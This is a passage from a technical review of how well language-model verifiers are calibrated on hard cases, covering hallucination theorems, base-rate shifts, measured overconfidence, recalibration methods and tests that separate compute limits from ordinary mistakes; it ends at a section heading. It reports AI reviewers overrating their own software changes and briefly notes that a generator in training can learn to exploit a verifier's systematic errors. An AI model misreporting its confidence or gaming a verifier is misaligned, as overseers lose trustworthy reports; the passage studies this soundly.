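None of this guarantees sensible probabilities on any particular day. A logical inductor that sets every price to zero on day 23 is still a logical inductor, because traders can make only a limited profit from one bad day. There also can't be a computable deadline by which every provable statement must reach a price near $1. If there were, a computer could identify all unprovable statements by waiting to see which ones missed the deadline, and no computer can do that. A logical inductor also gets more time to compute as the days pass, unlike a verifier with fixed compute. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their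 algorithm as impractical.

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) defines a standard with a fixed error instead of a limit. It requires that no test in a chosen class can distinguish real outcomes from outcomes drawn from the predicted probabilities with an advantage greater than ε. If the class includes a test for "the problem is hard and the answer is correct", the predicted and actual frequencies of that event differ by at most ε. This guarantee is weak for rare cases. If ε = 0.01 and 2% of problems are hard, the average score on hard problems could still be wrong by 0.01/0.02, or 50 percentage points.

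### Generation, validity and intractable questions

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a relationship between generating errors, judging validity and calibration. They consider a base model, which is a language model that has only learned to predict text, and use its own probabilities to judge responses. A response counts as valid if the model's probability of writing it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible wrong responses. With |V| as the number of valid responses, they show that

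generation error rate ≥ 2 × validity error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The validity error rate is measured on an even mix of valid responses and random wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares how often the model writes responses whose probability is above the threshold with how often those responses occur in the training distribution.

For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the validity error rate is 40%, the model must give wrong dates at least 79% of the time, minus δ. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small in base models, because a model with a large δ could reduce its training loss by rescaling those probabilities.

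The theorem shows that a calibrated model that is bad at judging validity must also generate errors. It only covers judgments based on the generator's own probability, so it does not show that a separate verifier is bad at judging. A verifier with more compute or a certificate could do better.

One appendix to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies the theorem to a computationally intractable question, "What is the decryption of h?", where h is an encrypted message and the model lacks the key. If the encryption is secure, no efficient classifier can do much better than chance at telling true decryptions from false ones. Suppose there are a million possible messages and the best efficient classifier is wrong at least 49.5% of the time. A model with δ = 0 must then give a wrong decryption at least 99% of the time. Yet a model can easily achieve δ = 0 by giving every message the same probability,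 one in a million.

A verifier shown an even mix of true and false decryptions could likewise score each one 0.50 and be calibrated. The secret key would act as a certificate. The example assumes secure encryption exists, which nobody has proved.

However, δ differs from the calibration of a verifier's scores. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors on the decryption question, but its δ would be 1 because that response never occurs in the training distribution for this example. Refusing to guess therefore counts as miscalibration under δ, so the theorem does not show that a verifier has to choose between calibration and admitting that a case is too hard.

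An earlier paper, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguishes arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, from systematic ones, such as the results of arithmetic. Calibrated base models must make errors on arbitrary facts that appear only once in the training data, but there is no such statistical reason for errors in arithmetic. Checks that exceed a compute budget mostly concern systematic facts, so computational hardness has to explain a verifier's errors on them.

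### Why a verifier may fail to report its doubt

Ordinary language-model training favours calibration even on questions that a model cannot answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70% on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time, lowering the probability reduces the training loss. The model can make this adjustment without being able to find the right answer, as long as it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

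Written reasoning makes that prediction harder, because the final answer depends on work the model has not yet done. In experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, base models were reliably calibrated when they answered directly, but not when they reasoned first. This is a concern for generative verifiers, whose extra reasoning can improve their verdicts while making their confidence less reliable. The explanation is partly conjecture, since Nakkiran and colleagues prove only weaker versions of some steps.

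Later training can also remove the incentive to express doubt. Kalai and colleagues show that when a grader gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", guessing is always the best policy. The same applies to a verifier rewarded only for correct verdicts. If 20% of the answers to hard problems are correct and the verifier cannot distinguish them from the rest, its best policy is to reject them all. A score of 0.20 would be much more informative to the user, but the verifier would get no extra reward for giving it. If training instead penalised squared error, a score of 0.20 would minimise the expected penalty.

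### The same verifier at a lower base rate

A verifier can also become miscalibrated when nothing about it changes. Suppose it has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.2, and it judges 1,000 answers at each of four base rates.

| Base rate | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 82% |
| 20% | 180 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 53% |
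| 5% | 45 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 19% |
| 1% | 9 of 10 | 198 of 990 | 4% |

If a developer fits the scores at a base rate of 50%, an accepted answer will score 0.82. At a base rate of 5%, accepted answers will still score 0.82 but will be correct only 19% of the time. Scores for rejected answers will also be too high, since 11% of them are correct at a base rate of 50% but only 0.7% at 5%. Hard problems have low base rates, so scores fitted on easy problems will overstate the chance that an answer to a hard one is correct.

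If the base rate changes from b to b′ and the error rates stay the same, a simple formula corrects the scores:

new odds = old odds × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)]

A score of 0.82 means odds of 4.5 to 1. Moving from a base rate of 50% to 5% divides the odds by 19, which gives 0.24 to 1, or a probability of 19%. The correction takes almost no compute, but it requires an estimate of the new base rate, which is hard to get when nobody knows the answers.

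The error rates may change too, as the true positive rates did in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. If the true positive rate in the example fell to 0.6 at a base rate of 5%, precision would be 14% instead of 19%, and the formula would still overstate it.

Low precision on hard problems is therefore weak evidence that a verifier has reached a compute limit. Feng and colleagues measured a precision of 31.5% on open Erdős problems. The error rates in the table would produce that precision if about 9% of the answers were correct, though other combinations of error rates and share of correct answers would also fit. If only 1% of the answers were correct, a verifier with a true positive rate of 0.9 could reach 90% precision only by accepting no more than about one in every 1,000 wrong answers.

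### Four combinations

These are extreme examples of each combination of discrimination and calibration, for hard problems with a base rate of 20%:

| Discrimination | Calibration | Score for correct answers | Score for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Good | Bad | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Bad | Bad | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Bad | Good | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With good discrimination and good calibration, the verifier's budget is enough for these cases, and a user can act on the scores directly.

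A verifier with good discrimination but bad calibration can still pick the best of several answers, because that depends only on their order. But if every wrong answer scores above 0.5, accepting everything above that threshold lets them all through. Refitting the scores on labelled answers from the same mix of problems corrects the calibration without giving the verifier more compute.

If both are bad, refitting would lower every score to 0.20. That would stop users from trusting wrong answers too much, but it would not help them find the correct ones.

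A compute limit by itself produces poor discrimination with good calibration. A missing fact produces the same pattern, as does a verifier whose verdicts are random but whose scores match the base rate. More reasoning tokens or a certificate may help if the cause is a compute limit, but the cause cannot be identified from the scores alone.

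## What do calibration measurements show on hard cases?

Published measurements show verifiers becoming overconfident on hard cases in some tests but not in others. In one test, a verifier became much worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones on hard mathematics problems, but its scores stayed slightly too low on average. Other verifiers gave answers to hard problems scores far above the share that were correct. Some of the evidence for overconfidence measures a generator's confidence in its own answer rather than a verifier's scores.

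### Measures of calibration

A reliability diagram groups answers into bins by the verifier's score, often ten bins of equal width, and plots each bin as a point. The horizontal axis shows the bin's mean score, and the vertical axis shows the share of its answers that are correct. For a calibrated verifier, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the scores are too high.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

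ECE = sum over bins b of (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, acc(b) is the share of answers in that bin that are correct, and conf(b) is their mean score. ECE does not show whether scores are too high or too low, so many papers also report overconfidence, the mean score of all answers minus the share that are correct. ECE is at least as large as the absolute value of this difference.

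The Brier score is the usual name for the mean squared error of the scores:

Brier = (1/N) · sum over answers i of (s_i − y_i)²

where s_i is the score of answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For both measures, lower is better.

The results below are for three sets of scores on the 100 invented answers from the first section. AUC, the usual name for that section's measure of discrimination, is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one.

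| Scores for the four groups | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.60, 0.20, 0.05 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| 0.50 for every answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A low ECE alone is weak evidence that a verifier is good. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) warn in *Know What You Don't Know* that a predictor can score well on binned measures by returning the same average every time.

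Bins can also hide errors. Suppose a verifier gives 100 answers a score of 0.61 and 90 of them are correct, then gives another 100 a score of 0.69 and only 40 are correct. Both groups fall in the bin from 0.6 to 0.7, where the mean score and the share correct are both 0.65. The bin adds nothing to the ECE, although both scores are far from their group's accuracy and the less accurate group has the higher score.

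### A verifier that lost discrimination

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) studied when to pass an answer on to a more resource-intensive check. Their paper, *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, reports unusually complete statistics on verifier scores by problem difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini solved problems from MATH, a benchmark whose problems are graded in difficulty from level 1 to level 5. DeepSeek-Chat, the verifier, read each solution and returned only a number from 0 to 1. GPT-4o labelled each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with the known solution.

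| MATH level | Answers correct | Mean score of correct answers | Mean score of wrong answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.2% | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 82.7% | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 47.9% | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

The gap between the mean scores of correct and wrong answers shrank from 0.57 at level 2 to 0.37 at level 5, because the mean for correct answers fell by 0.26 while the mean for wrong answers fell by only 0.07. Zhou and colleagues' verifiers also rejected a larger share of correct answers as problems got harder.

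The overall mean score follows from these figures. At level 5 it is 0.479 × 0.64 + 0.521 × 0.26, or about 0.44, which is slightly below the 0.479 of answers that were correct. The same calculation gives the other levels:

| MATH level | Share correct | Overall mean score | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.86 | 0.089 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.827 | 0.77 | 0.128 | 0.143 |
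| 5 | 0.479 | 0.44 | 0.203 | 0.250 |

The mean score was too low at every level, by about 0.07, 0.06 and 0.04. This verifier therefore became worse at separating correct from incorrect answers on harder problems, without becoming overconfident on average. It could still have been overconfident in part of the score range, for example if fewer than 90% of the level 5 answers that it scored 0.90 were correct.

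Raw Brier scores are not comparable across levels of difficulty, because outcomes are harder to predict when half the answers are correct than when nearly all of them are. The last column gives b(1 − b), the score a verifier would get by assigning every answer the base rate b. Although the Brier score more than doubled from level 2 to level 5, DeepSeek-Chat improved relative to this constant forecast, from 24% worse to 19% better.

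The level 2 result also proves that the scores were miscalibrated there, because calibrated scores cannot do worse than the constant forecast. At least 0.017 of the 0.089 Brier score must be calibration error. This is the clearest evidence of miscalibration for this verifier, and it comes from the easiest problems in the table.

### Verifiers that score hard answers too high

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports the opposite change in a single-pass verifier with 26 billion parameters, built by the authors' company, FuturixAI. They fitted its scores to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then used the frozen scores as rewards while training a generator, Qwen3-1.7B. On the full set of training problems, the scores were slightly too low, with an ECE of 0.074 and an AUC of 0.956. In a separate run, they trained only on the 1,758 problems that the generator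 had solved at most three times in eight attempts. In that run the scores were too high, averaging 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct, and AUC fell to 0.89.

A change in base rate could explain much of this. Of the answers used for fitting, 36% were correct, compared with 17% on the hard problems. Correcting for that fall would turn a score of 0.50 into 0.27. The base rate on the full training set was probably well above 36%, because the generator answered correctly in at least half its attempts on more than two thirds of the problems there.

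On the hard problems, the verifier's accept-or-reject decisions were less lenient than its scores suggest. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepted 65% of the correct answers and 9–10% of the wrong ones. Overall, it accepted about 19% of answers, close to the 17% that were correct. A verifier can thus be overconfident on average and still reject about a third of the correct answers.

Errors were much larger when language models reviewed software changes. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. Each model then reviewed its own proposed changes and estimated the chance that they worked. It could read the code but not run it. The table compares their results with those of the two mathematics verifiers.

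| Verifier | Answers judged | Share correct | Mean score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | MATH level 5 | 48% | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| FuturixAI's verifier | Hard MATH problems | 17% | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Software changes | 35% | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software changes | 22% | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software changes | 27% | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Poor discrimination and overconfidence can occur separately. FuturixAI's verifier was best at separating correct answers from incorrect ones but scored answers too high, while DeepSeek-Chat separated them less well and scored them slightly too low. The software reviewers discriminated poorly and were overconfident.

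Every reviewer was overconfident about every model's changes, so judging their own work does not fully explain the reviewers' overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex scored its own changes 23 percentage points higher than other models' changes, but Gemini 3 Pro preferred GPT's changes to its own. Kaddour and colleagues had no set of easy tasks for comparison, so their results do not show that overconfidence increases with difficulty.

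Park and colleagues tested the step verifier Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on easier and harder problems, using partial solutions by six generators. They had the generator finish each partial solution many times and compared the verifier's score with the share of attempts that reached the right answer. Expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.10 and 0.28 on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and between 0.24 and 0.51 on the harder AIME competition problems. ECE was higher on AIME for five of the six generators, mostly because the verifier's scores were too high.

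However, these scores do not necessarily reflect wrong judgments about the steps. A weak generator may write a sound first step and then usually fail later. A verifier that scores this step highly has judged it correctly, but the comparison counts the score as an overestimate. Park and colleagues note that the chance of success depends on the generator and that the verifier's input does not identify the generator. Their results are good evidence against reading a step score as the chance of a correct final answer, but weaker evidence that the verifier misses errors on hard problems.

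### A generator's confidence in its own answer

A generator's confidence is a poor substitute for a verifier's score. A generator normally gives the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, so whatever caused a wrong answer may also raise its confidence in that answer. A separate verifier scores an answer from another model and may have different weaknesses. When studies of overconfidence prompt language models for a stated probability, they usually measure the generator's confidence.

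*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on a task whose difficulty could be varied without changing the type of question. Each model was given a person's sex and minimum age, then guessed the person's age at death and stated its confidence that the guess would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables give the true probability. For guesses within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

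Confidence fell on harder questions, but by less than accuracy did. The result was overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, a pattern known in research on people as the hard–easy effect. The effect was much weaker in the five reasoning models. For every 10-point drop in the best achievable chance of success, overconfidence increased by less than 2 points in the reasoning models and by about 7 in the others.

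No amount of computation can reveal when a particular person will die, so this test measures whether a model's confidence reflects how uncertain a question is. The better results of reasoning models are still encouraging for verifiers, because a verifier that can detect a hard case can lower its score even if it cannot complete the check. In another part of the study, the models acted as verifiers, judging answers they were given, about half of them deliberately false. The models were overconfident there too, but Michael and colleagues did not vary the difficulty of those answers.

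Training can make a generator more overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with rewards for correct final answers and tested it on AIME problems from 2024. Its accuracy improved, but its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a version of expected calibration error (ECE) that counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

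Ma and colleagues show that the reward in this kind of training does not discourage extreme confidence. Their proof does not support their stronger claim that the training inevitably concentrates a model's probability on a single solution, because a model that divides its probability among several correct solutions earns the same reward. When they rewarded the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, average ECE over five mathematics benchmarks fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128, and accuracy matched that of ordinary reward training.

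A model can have low calibration error on very hard problems largely because it expects to fail. In *TCSAlgBench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to prove 398 research theorems in theoretical computer science and state their confidence in each proof. Three runs of GPT-5.5 then voted on whether to accept each proof. Calibration error here is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and acceptance in each bin.

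| Generator and reasoning effort | Proofs accepted | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, high | 2.0% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 10.8% | 19.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 15.6% | 4.3 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 18.1% | 10.8 points |

Claude Opus 4.8 has the lowest error in the table and the fewest accepted proofs. At its acceptance rate, a model that stated zero confidence in every proof would have an error of about 2 points. Yang and colleagues point out that the low error does not show that the model can identify its rare accepted proofs. Stating zero confidence in every proof would have given GPT-5.5 an error of roughly 11 points, compared with 19.1 for its actual estimates. These results don't measure the calibration of the GPT-5.5 verifier, because its votes serve as the labels.

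### How the choice of hard cases can create the pattern

A researcher can produce a hard–easy effect from a perfectly calibrated verifier by using its own mistakes to decide which problems are hard. Suppose a verifier scores every answer 0.75 and 75% of the answers to every problem are correct. It judges four answers to each of 1,000 problems and accepts them all, so every wrong answer is a mistake. Chance alone gives roughly this result:

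| Mistakes in four answers | Problems | Mean score | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 316 | 0.75 | 100% |
| One | 422 | 0.75 | 75% |
| Two or more | 262 | 0.75 | 45% |

All 1,000 problems are equally hard, but if the researcher calls the last group hard and the first group easy, the verifier appears overconfident by 30 percentage points on the "hard" problems and underconfident by 25 on the "easy" ones. If the verifier judged four new answers to each of the 262 "hard" problems, about 75% of those answers would be correct. This is regression to the mean, in which groups chosen for an extreme result tend to be closer to average when measured again.

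Using the same verdicts to sort problems by difficulty and to measure a verifier's calibration can bias the result. Researchers can avoid this by measuring difficulty without the verifier's verdicts, or by sorting problems with some attempts and measuring calibration on others. Kiyani and colleagues took the first approach using the benchmark's levels, as did Michael and colleagues using life tables. Agnihotri and Kapoor selected problems based on the generator's failures, not the verifier's mistakes. Kong and colleagues kept only proofs on which another model's verdicts varied, so their benchmark would be poorly suited to estimating calibration on proofs in general.

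Random error in the scores can also produce overconfidence on hard cases, even if the researcher chooses those cases properly. If an answer has a 5% chance of being correct, its score can be too low by at most 0.05 but too high by up to 0.95, so large errors push the average score up; they push it down when the chance is 95%. Michael and colleagues consider this noise the simplest explanation of the hard–easy effect, and cite earlier work on people by Erev, Wallsten and Budescu. Juslin, Winman and Olsson argued in 2000 that such statistical effects, including regression and the limited range of the scale, account for much of the evidence for the hard–easy effect in people.

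If the researcher's selection creates the apparent overconfidence on hard cases, the scores may be fine as they are, but if noise creates it, the scores on those cases are too high and a user who trusts them will accept too many wrong answers. Neither explanation requires a compute limit, so overconfidence on hard cases is poor evidence that a verifier has reached one.

### What recalibration can correct

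Besides the lookup table described earlier, a common way to recalibrate scores is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, to labelled answers:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

Agnihotri and Kapoor's fit had a = 1.036 and b = −0.556, which turns a score of 0.50 into 0.36. Any fit with a positive a keeps the answers in the same order, so AUC does not change.

They demonstrate this on individual solution steps from ProcessBench. With 100 labelled solutions for fitting, the ECE of an ordinary language model fell from 0.211 to 0.015 and that of FuturixAI's verifier from 0.073 to 0.011, while their AUCs stayed at 0.940 and 0.972. Kaddour and colleagues' results show the same limit where discrimination is poor. Platt scaling reduced the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex as a reviewer from 0.42 to 0.01, but with an AUC of 0.58, the recalibrated scores can move little from the base rate of 35%. They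 would therefore help little in choosing which software changes to accept.

A calibration fitted to one kind of problem may not hold for another. When Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the calibration they had fitted to mathematics problems to computer programs, ECE was 0.142, and refitting on 100 labelled programs lowered it to 0.090. They also suggest refitting for the hard mathematics problems but have not tested it. Hundreds of labels may be easy to get for benchmark problems but not for problems that nobody has solved.

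Park and colleagues found that three standard calibration methods fitted on MATH problems typically failed on AIME. Each method applied one rule to all scores, although the size of the error varied with the problem and the step. They got better results by retraining the verifier's final layer to predict several quantiles of a generator's success rate, such as a cautious estimate that the true rate should exceed 90% of the time. The retrained layer can use the network's internal representation of a solution rather than only rescale its score, so it may also improve discrimination.

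After retraining on 500 MATH questions, ECE on AIME was below 0.10 for all six generators. It fell most for Llama-3.2-1B, from 0.236 to 0.004. But that model solved only 0.4% of the AIME problems, so a verifier that scored every partial solution zero would probably have had about the same ECE.

It is less clear whether better calibration makes a verifier more useful as a training reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B with several rewards and tested it on MATH500. Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with FuturixAI's verifier, almost the same as the 76.9% from training with the answer key. An ordinary language model of the same size, whose scores were about twice as far off during training, raised accuracy to 75.5%. With only one training run per reward, the 1.3-point difference between FuturixAI's verifier and the ordinary model is too small to be reliable.

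Their training method also cancels some calibration errors. It compares each answer's reward with the average for eight answers to the same problem, so adding 0.10 to all eight scores changes nothing. When they trained only on hard problems, training with their reward gave 74.1% and training with the answer key gave 75.3%, again too close to be sure of a difference. They attribute the shortfall to overconfidence, but the drop in AUC to 0.89 is at least as plausible a cause, because a reward that ranks the eight answers wrongly trains the generator to favor worse answers.

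Changing how a verifier checks an answer can improve discrimination, which rescaling cannot do. Kaddour and colleagues told reviewers to look actively for bugs before estimating the chance of success, which lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered scores by about the same amount for working and failing changes, so Platt scaling could have achieved the same improvement. For Claude Opus 4.5, scores fell by 0.16 on failing changes and 0.08 on working ones, and AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. This rise may have been due to chance, since the study had only 100 tasks. If it was real, some of the original errors were avoidable without a larger model, although the bug-hunting reviews took nearly twice as many steps.

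## Which tests tell a compute limit from an ordinary mistake?

A wrong verdict on a hard case has at least six possible causes, and error rates and calibration measurements rarely show which one is responsible. Suppose a generator proposes a staff schedule that has to follow 300 rules. The answer key marks the schedule as wrong because it breaks rule 212, but the verifier accepts it. These are the rival explanations:

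- Random slip: the verifier misread rule 212 this time, but would usually notice the violation.
- Misplaced threshold: it gave the schedule a score of 0.55 and accepts anything above 0.5, although sound schedules nearly always score above 0.9.
- Missing knowledge: rule 212 forbids work on public holidays, and the verifier does not know that the day in question is one.
- Sensitivity to wording: the schedule came with a confident summary, and the verifier would have rejected it without the summary.
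- Wrong label: the schedule follows every rule, and the answer key is mistaken.
- Compute limit: the verifier had enough tokens to check only the first 150 rules.

Only the last of these is a compute-limit failure. The table shows what each explanation predicts for seven tests. "Persists" means the verdict still disagrees with the original label.

| Test | Random slip | Misplaced threshold | Missing knowledge | Sensitivity to wording | Wrong label | Compute limit |
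|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the verdict and take a majority | Corrected | Persists | Persists, or stays a guess | Persists | Persists | Persists, or stays a guess |
| Raise the token budget on the same case | Corrected if the verifier rechecks its work | Usually persists | Sometimes corrected | Usually persists | Persists | Corrected once the budget is large enough |
| Supply a certificate or split the check into steps | Often corrected | Usually persists | Persists unless the certificate contains the fact | May change | Persists | Corrected |
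| Supply the missing fact | Same as repeating | Persists | Corrected | Usually persists | Persists | Persists |
| Reword the answer | Same as repeating | Persists | Persists | Changes | Persists | Persists |
| Audit the label | Label is right | Label is right | Label is right | Label is right | Label is wrong | Label is right |
| Run a size ladder | Errors rise gradually with size | Errors go mostly in one direction at every size | No trend with size | No trend with size | Errors disappear | Errors jump at a size that grows with the budget |

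The label audit should come first, because a wrong label makes the other results misleading. No test in the table specifically identifies a misplaced threshold, but the scores can reveal one. In the example, raising the threshold to 0.75 would correct the verdict while rejecting few sound schedules. If sound and faulty schedules had the same scores, no threshold could separate them.

A compute limit and an ordinary mistake can also contribute to the same error. A verifier that runs out of tokens still has to return a verdict, and whether it tends to accept or reject depends on its threshold.

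### Random and systematic errors

*Checking the Checkers* divides errors differently, using a distinction from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on anything else about the question or response. It is systematic if some feature of the response, such as its layout or a particular word, makes the error more likely. The survey also calls errors systematic when they are tied to particular inputs.

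Compute-limit failures are systematic because they depend on the size of the check. Errors from missing knowledge or sensitivity to wording are also systematic, so showing that an error is systematic can rule out a random slip but does not establish that a compute limit caused it.

Overall error rates do not show whether errors are random or systematic. A verifier that accepts a random 10% of wrong answers has the same false positive rate as one that accepts every wrong answer starting with a certain word, if 10% of wrong answers start with that word. But a generator in training can learn to exploit only the second verifier.

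A verifier that always chooses the most probable next token will usually return the same verdict on the same case, so even a random error in this sense may recur every time. A repetition test therefore needs some randomness in how the verifier chooses tokens.

### Repeating the verdict

Suppose each verdict on a case is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. A majority of nine is wrong when at least five of the verdicts are:

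P(majority wrong) = sum over k from 5 to 9 of (9 choose k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ

If each verdict has a 30% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If that chance is 70%, the majority is wrong about 90% of the time. Voting favors the verdict the verifier gives more often on each case, whether or not that verdict is right.

The average over many cases can hide this. These three invented verifiers have the same error rate on a single verdict:

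| Verifier | Errors with one verdict | Errors with a majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong 30% of the time on every case | 30% | 10% |
| Always wrong on 30% of cases, never on the rest | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong 70% of the time on a third of cases, 10% on the rest | 30% | 30% |

Voting leaves the last verifier's average unchanged, but it almost eliminates errors on the easier cases and makes the verifier wrong about 90% of the time on the harder ones. Researchers should therefore report repetition results for each case.

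Replacing nine samples from one model with nine different models does not guarantee independence either. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which nine frontier judges were equivalent to about two independent votes.

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, ran a large repetition test. Two language models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, scored their own answers to mathematics, programming and puzzle problems, with 128 answers per problem. For each pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the researchers repeated the scoring procedure 20 times to estimate p, the probability that the wrong answer scores at least as high as the correct one. They then split this error into two parts:

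p = p² + p(1 − p)

They call the first part squared bias and the second part variance. For a pair ranked wrongly 30% of the time, the parts are 0.09 and 0.21. For a pair ranked wrongly 70% of the time, they are 0.49 and 0.21, so the variance is the same even though the first pair is usually ranked correctly and the second usually isn't.

As the models averaged more judgments per answer, variance generally fell, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that bias makes up 91–99% of the ranking error as compute grows. This percentage is less informative than it sounds, because averaging makes any ranking more consistent, so the error left after enough averaging must be nearly all bias.

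The amount of error that remained is better evidence. Even with the paper's best method, the share of problems where the model picked a correct answer levelled off an average of 14.3 percentage points below the share where at least one of the 128 answers was correct. Random mistakes cannot explain most of that gap.

Error that persists across repeated checks could come from a compute limit or from something else, because repetition adds samples without making any one check longer. Some of this error was avoidable, since models had less bias when they scored several answers together than when they scored each one alone. Comparing answers helped them recognise the correct ones. Larger groups did not always help, and groups of eight increased the bias on programming problems.

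### Raising the token budget

A token cap limits how much a verifier can write, while a reasoning-effort setting changes how much it tends to write. If a verifier that is not told its cap finishes in 3,000 tokens under a cap of 5,000, raising the cap to 10,000 should make no difference beyond sampling noise. A budget test should therefore record whether the verifier reached the cap.

Several studies have varied one of these settings while keeping the model fixed. Pandit and colleagues changed the reasoning effort of verifiers checking steps in olympiad solutions, and *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) did the same for whole proofs. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested whether a judge could spot omissions in AI-written clinical notes. *Less Is More* (2026) changed the token cap for a model that judged mathematical statements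 true or false.

| Verifier | Task | Change in budget | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | Olympiad solution steps | Low to high effort | Balanced F1 | 59.7 to 70.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Olympiad solution steps | Low to high effort | Balanced F1 | 61.5 to 74.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Whole proofs | Minimal to extra-high effort | Agreement with labels | 72% to 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Whole proofs | About 2,400 to 10,400 reasoning tokens | Agreement with labels | 84% to 84% |
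| Clinical-note judge | Omissions | No reasoning to high effort | Paired score | 0.546 to 0.669 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Mathematical statements | 2,048 to 8,192 token cap | Accuracy | 50% to 85% |

Gemma's result is the clearest compute-limit failure in the table. At the smaller cap, it output "true" for every problem because it ran out of tokens while searching for a counterexample and fell back on its provisional verdict of "true". Without a record of the unfinished searches, this would look like a badly misplaced threshold. *Less Is More* rightly calls the result a configuration artefact rather than a limit of the model, since the same network and prompt did much better with four times as many tokens.

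Gemini's average stayed the same, although ten of its 200 verdicts changed between the two settings. It disagreed with the labels on 32 proofs at each setting, so five of the changes must have been corrections and five new errors. The other 27 disagreements remained after a fourfold increase in reasoning. Those proofs may need far more computation, but wrong labels, missing knowledge or a misplaced threshold would explain the result equally well.

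Balanced F1 can improve without a verifier getting better at telling correct steps from incorrect ones. In Pandit and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 97.5% of correct steps and rejected 43.7% of incorrect ones, which gives a balanced F1 of about 60. If a stricter threshold changed those rates to 87.5% and 53.7%, balanced F1 would rise to about 67, though the average of the two rates would stay the same. Some of the gains from higher effort could come from a similar change in threshold.

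The clinical judge's improvement is harder to attribute to a change in threshold. Without reasoning, the judge flagged 23.0% of omissions and 21.9% of complete notes. With the same prompt and high reasoning effort, the reported rates were 32.1% and 2.1%. Both rates improved, whereas a threshold change alone normally improves one and worsens the other.

Longer reasoning also helped where more samples did not. Pandit and colleagues drew 32 low-effort verdicts from gpt-oss-20B and simulated majority votes over 4 to 16 of them. The votes scored little better than a single low-effort verdict and did not approach the high-effort result. The researchers attribute this to checking steps being inherently sequential. That plausibly describes how the model works, but a network can in principle check a fully written-out argument in parallel. Low-effort verdicts might also share a tendency to accept faulty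 steps, and voting cannot correct an error that most of the votes contain.

Zhou and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which caught more errors on easier problems but still often missed errors by strong generators. A larger compute budget might have been enough for the easier checks but not the harder ones. But the models would show the same pattern if they lacked the knowledge needed for the hard problems.

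A budget effect alone is weak evidence of a compute limit because a verifier can use extra tokens to correct slips by repeating a calculation, or to recall a missing fact by writing down related ones. More reasoning can also make it stricter. For methods that spend extra compute, *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) recommends comparing against a run that has a larger budget from the start and counting how often the extra work changes a correct answer.

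### Certificates, facts and wording

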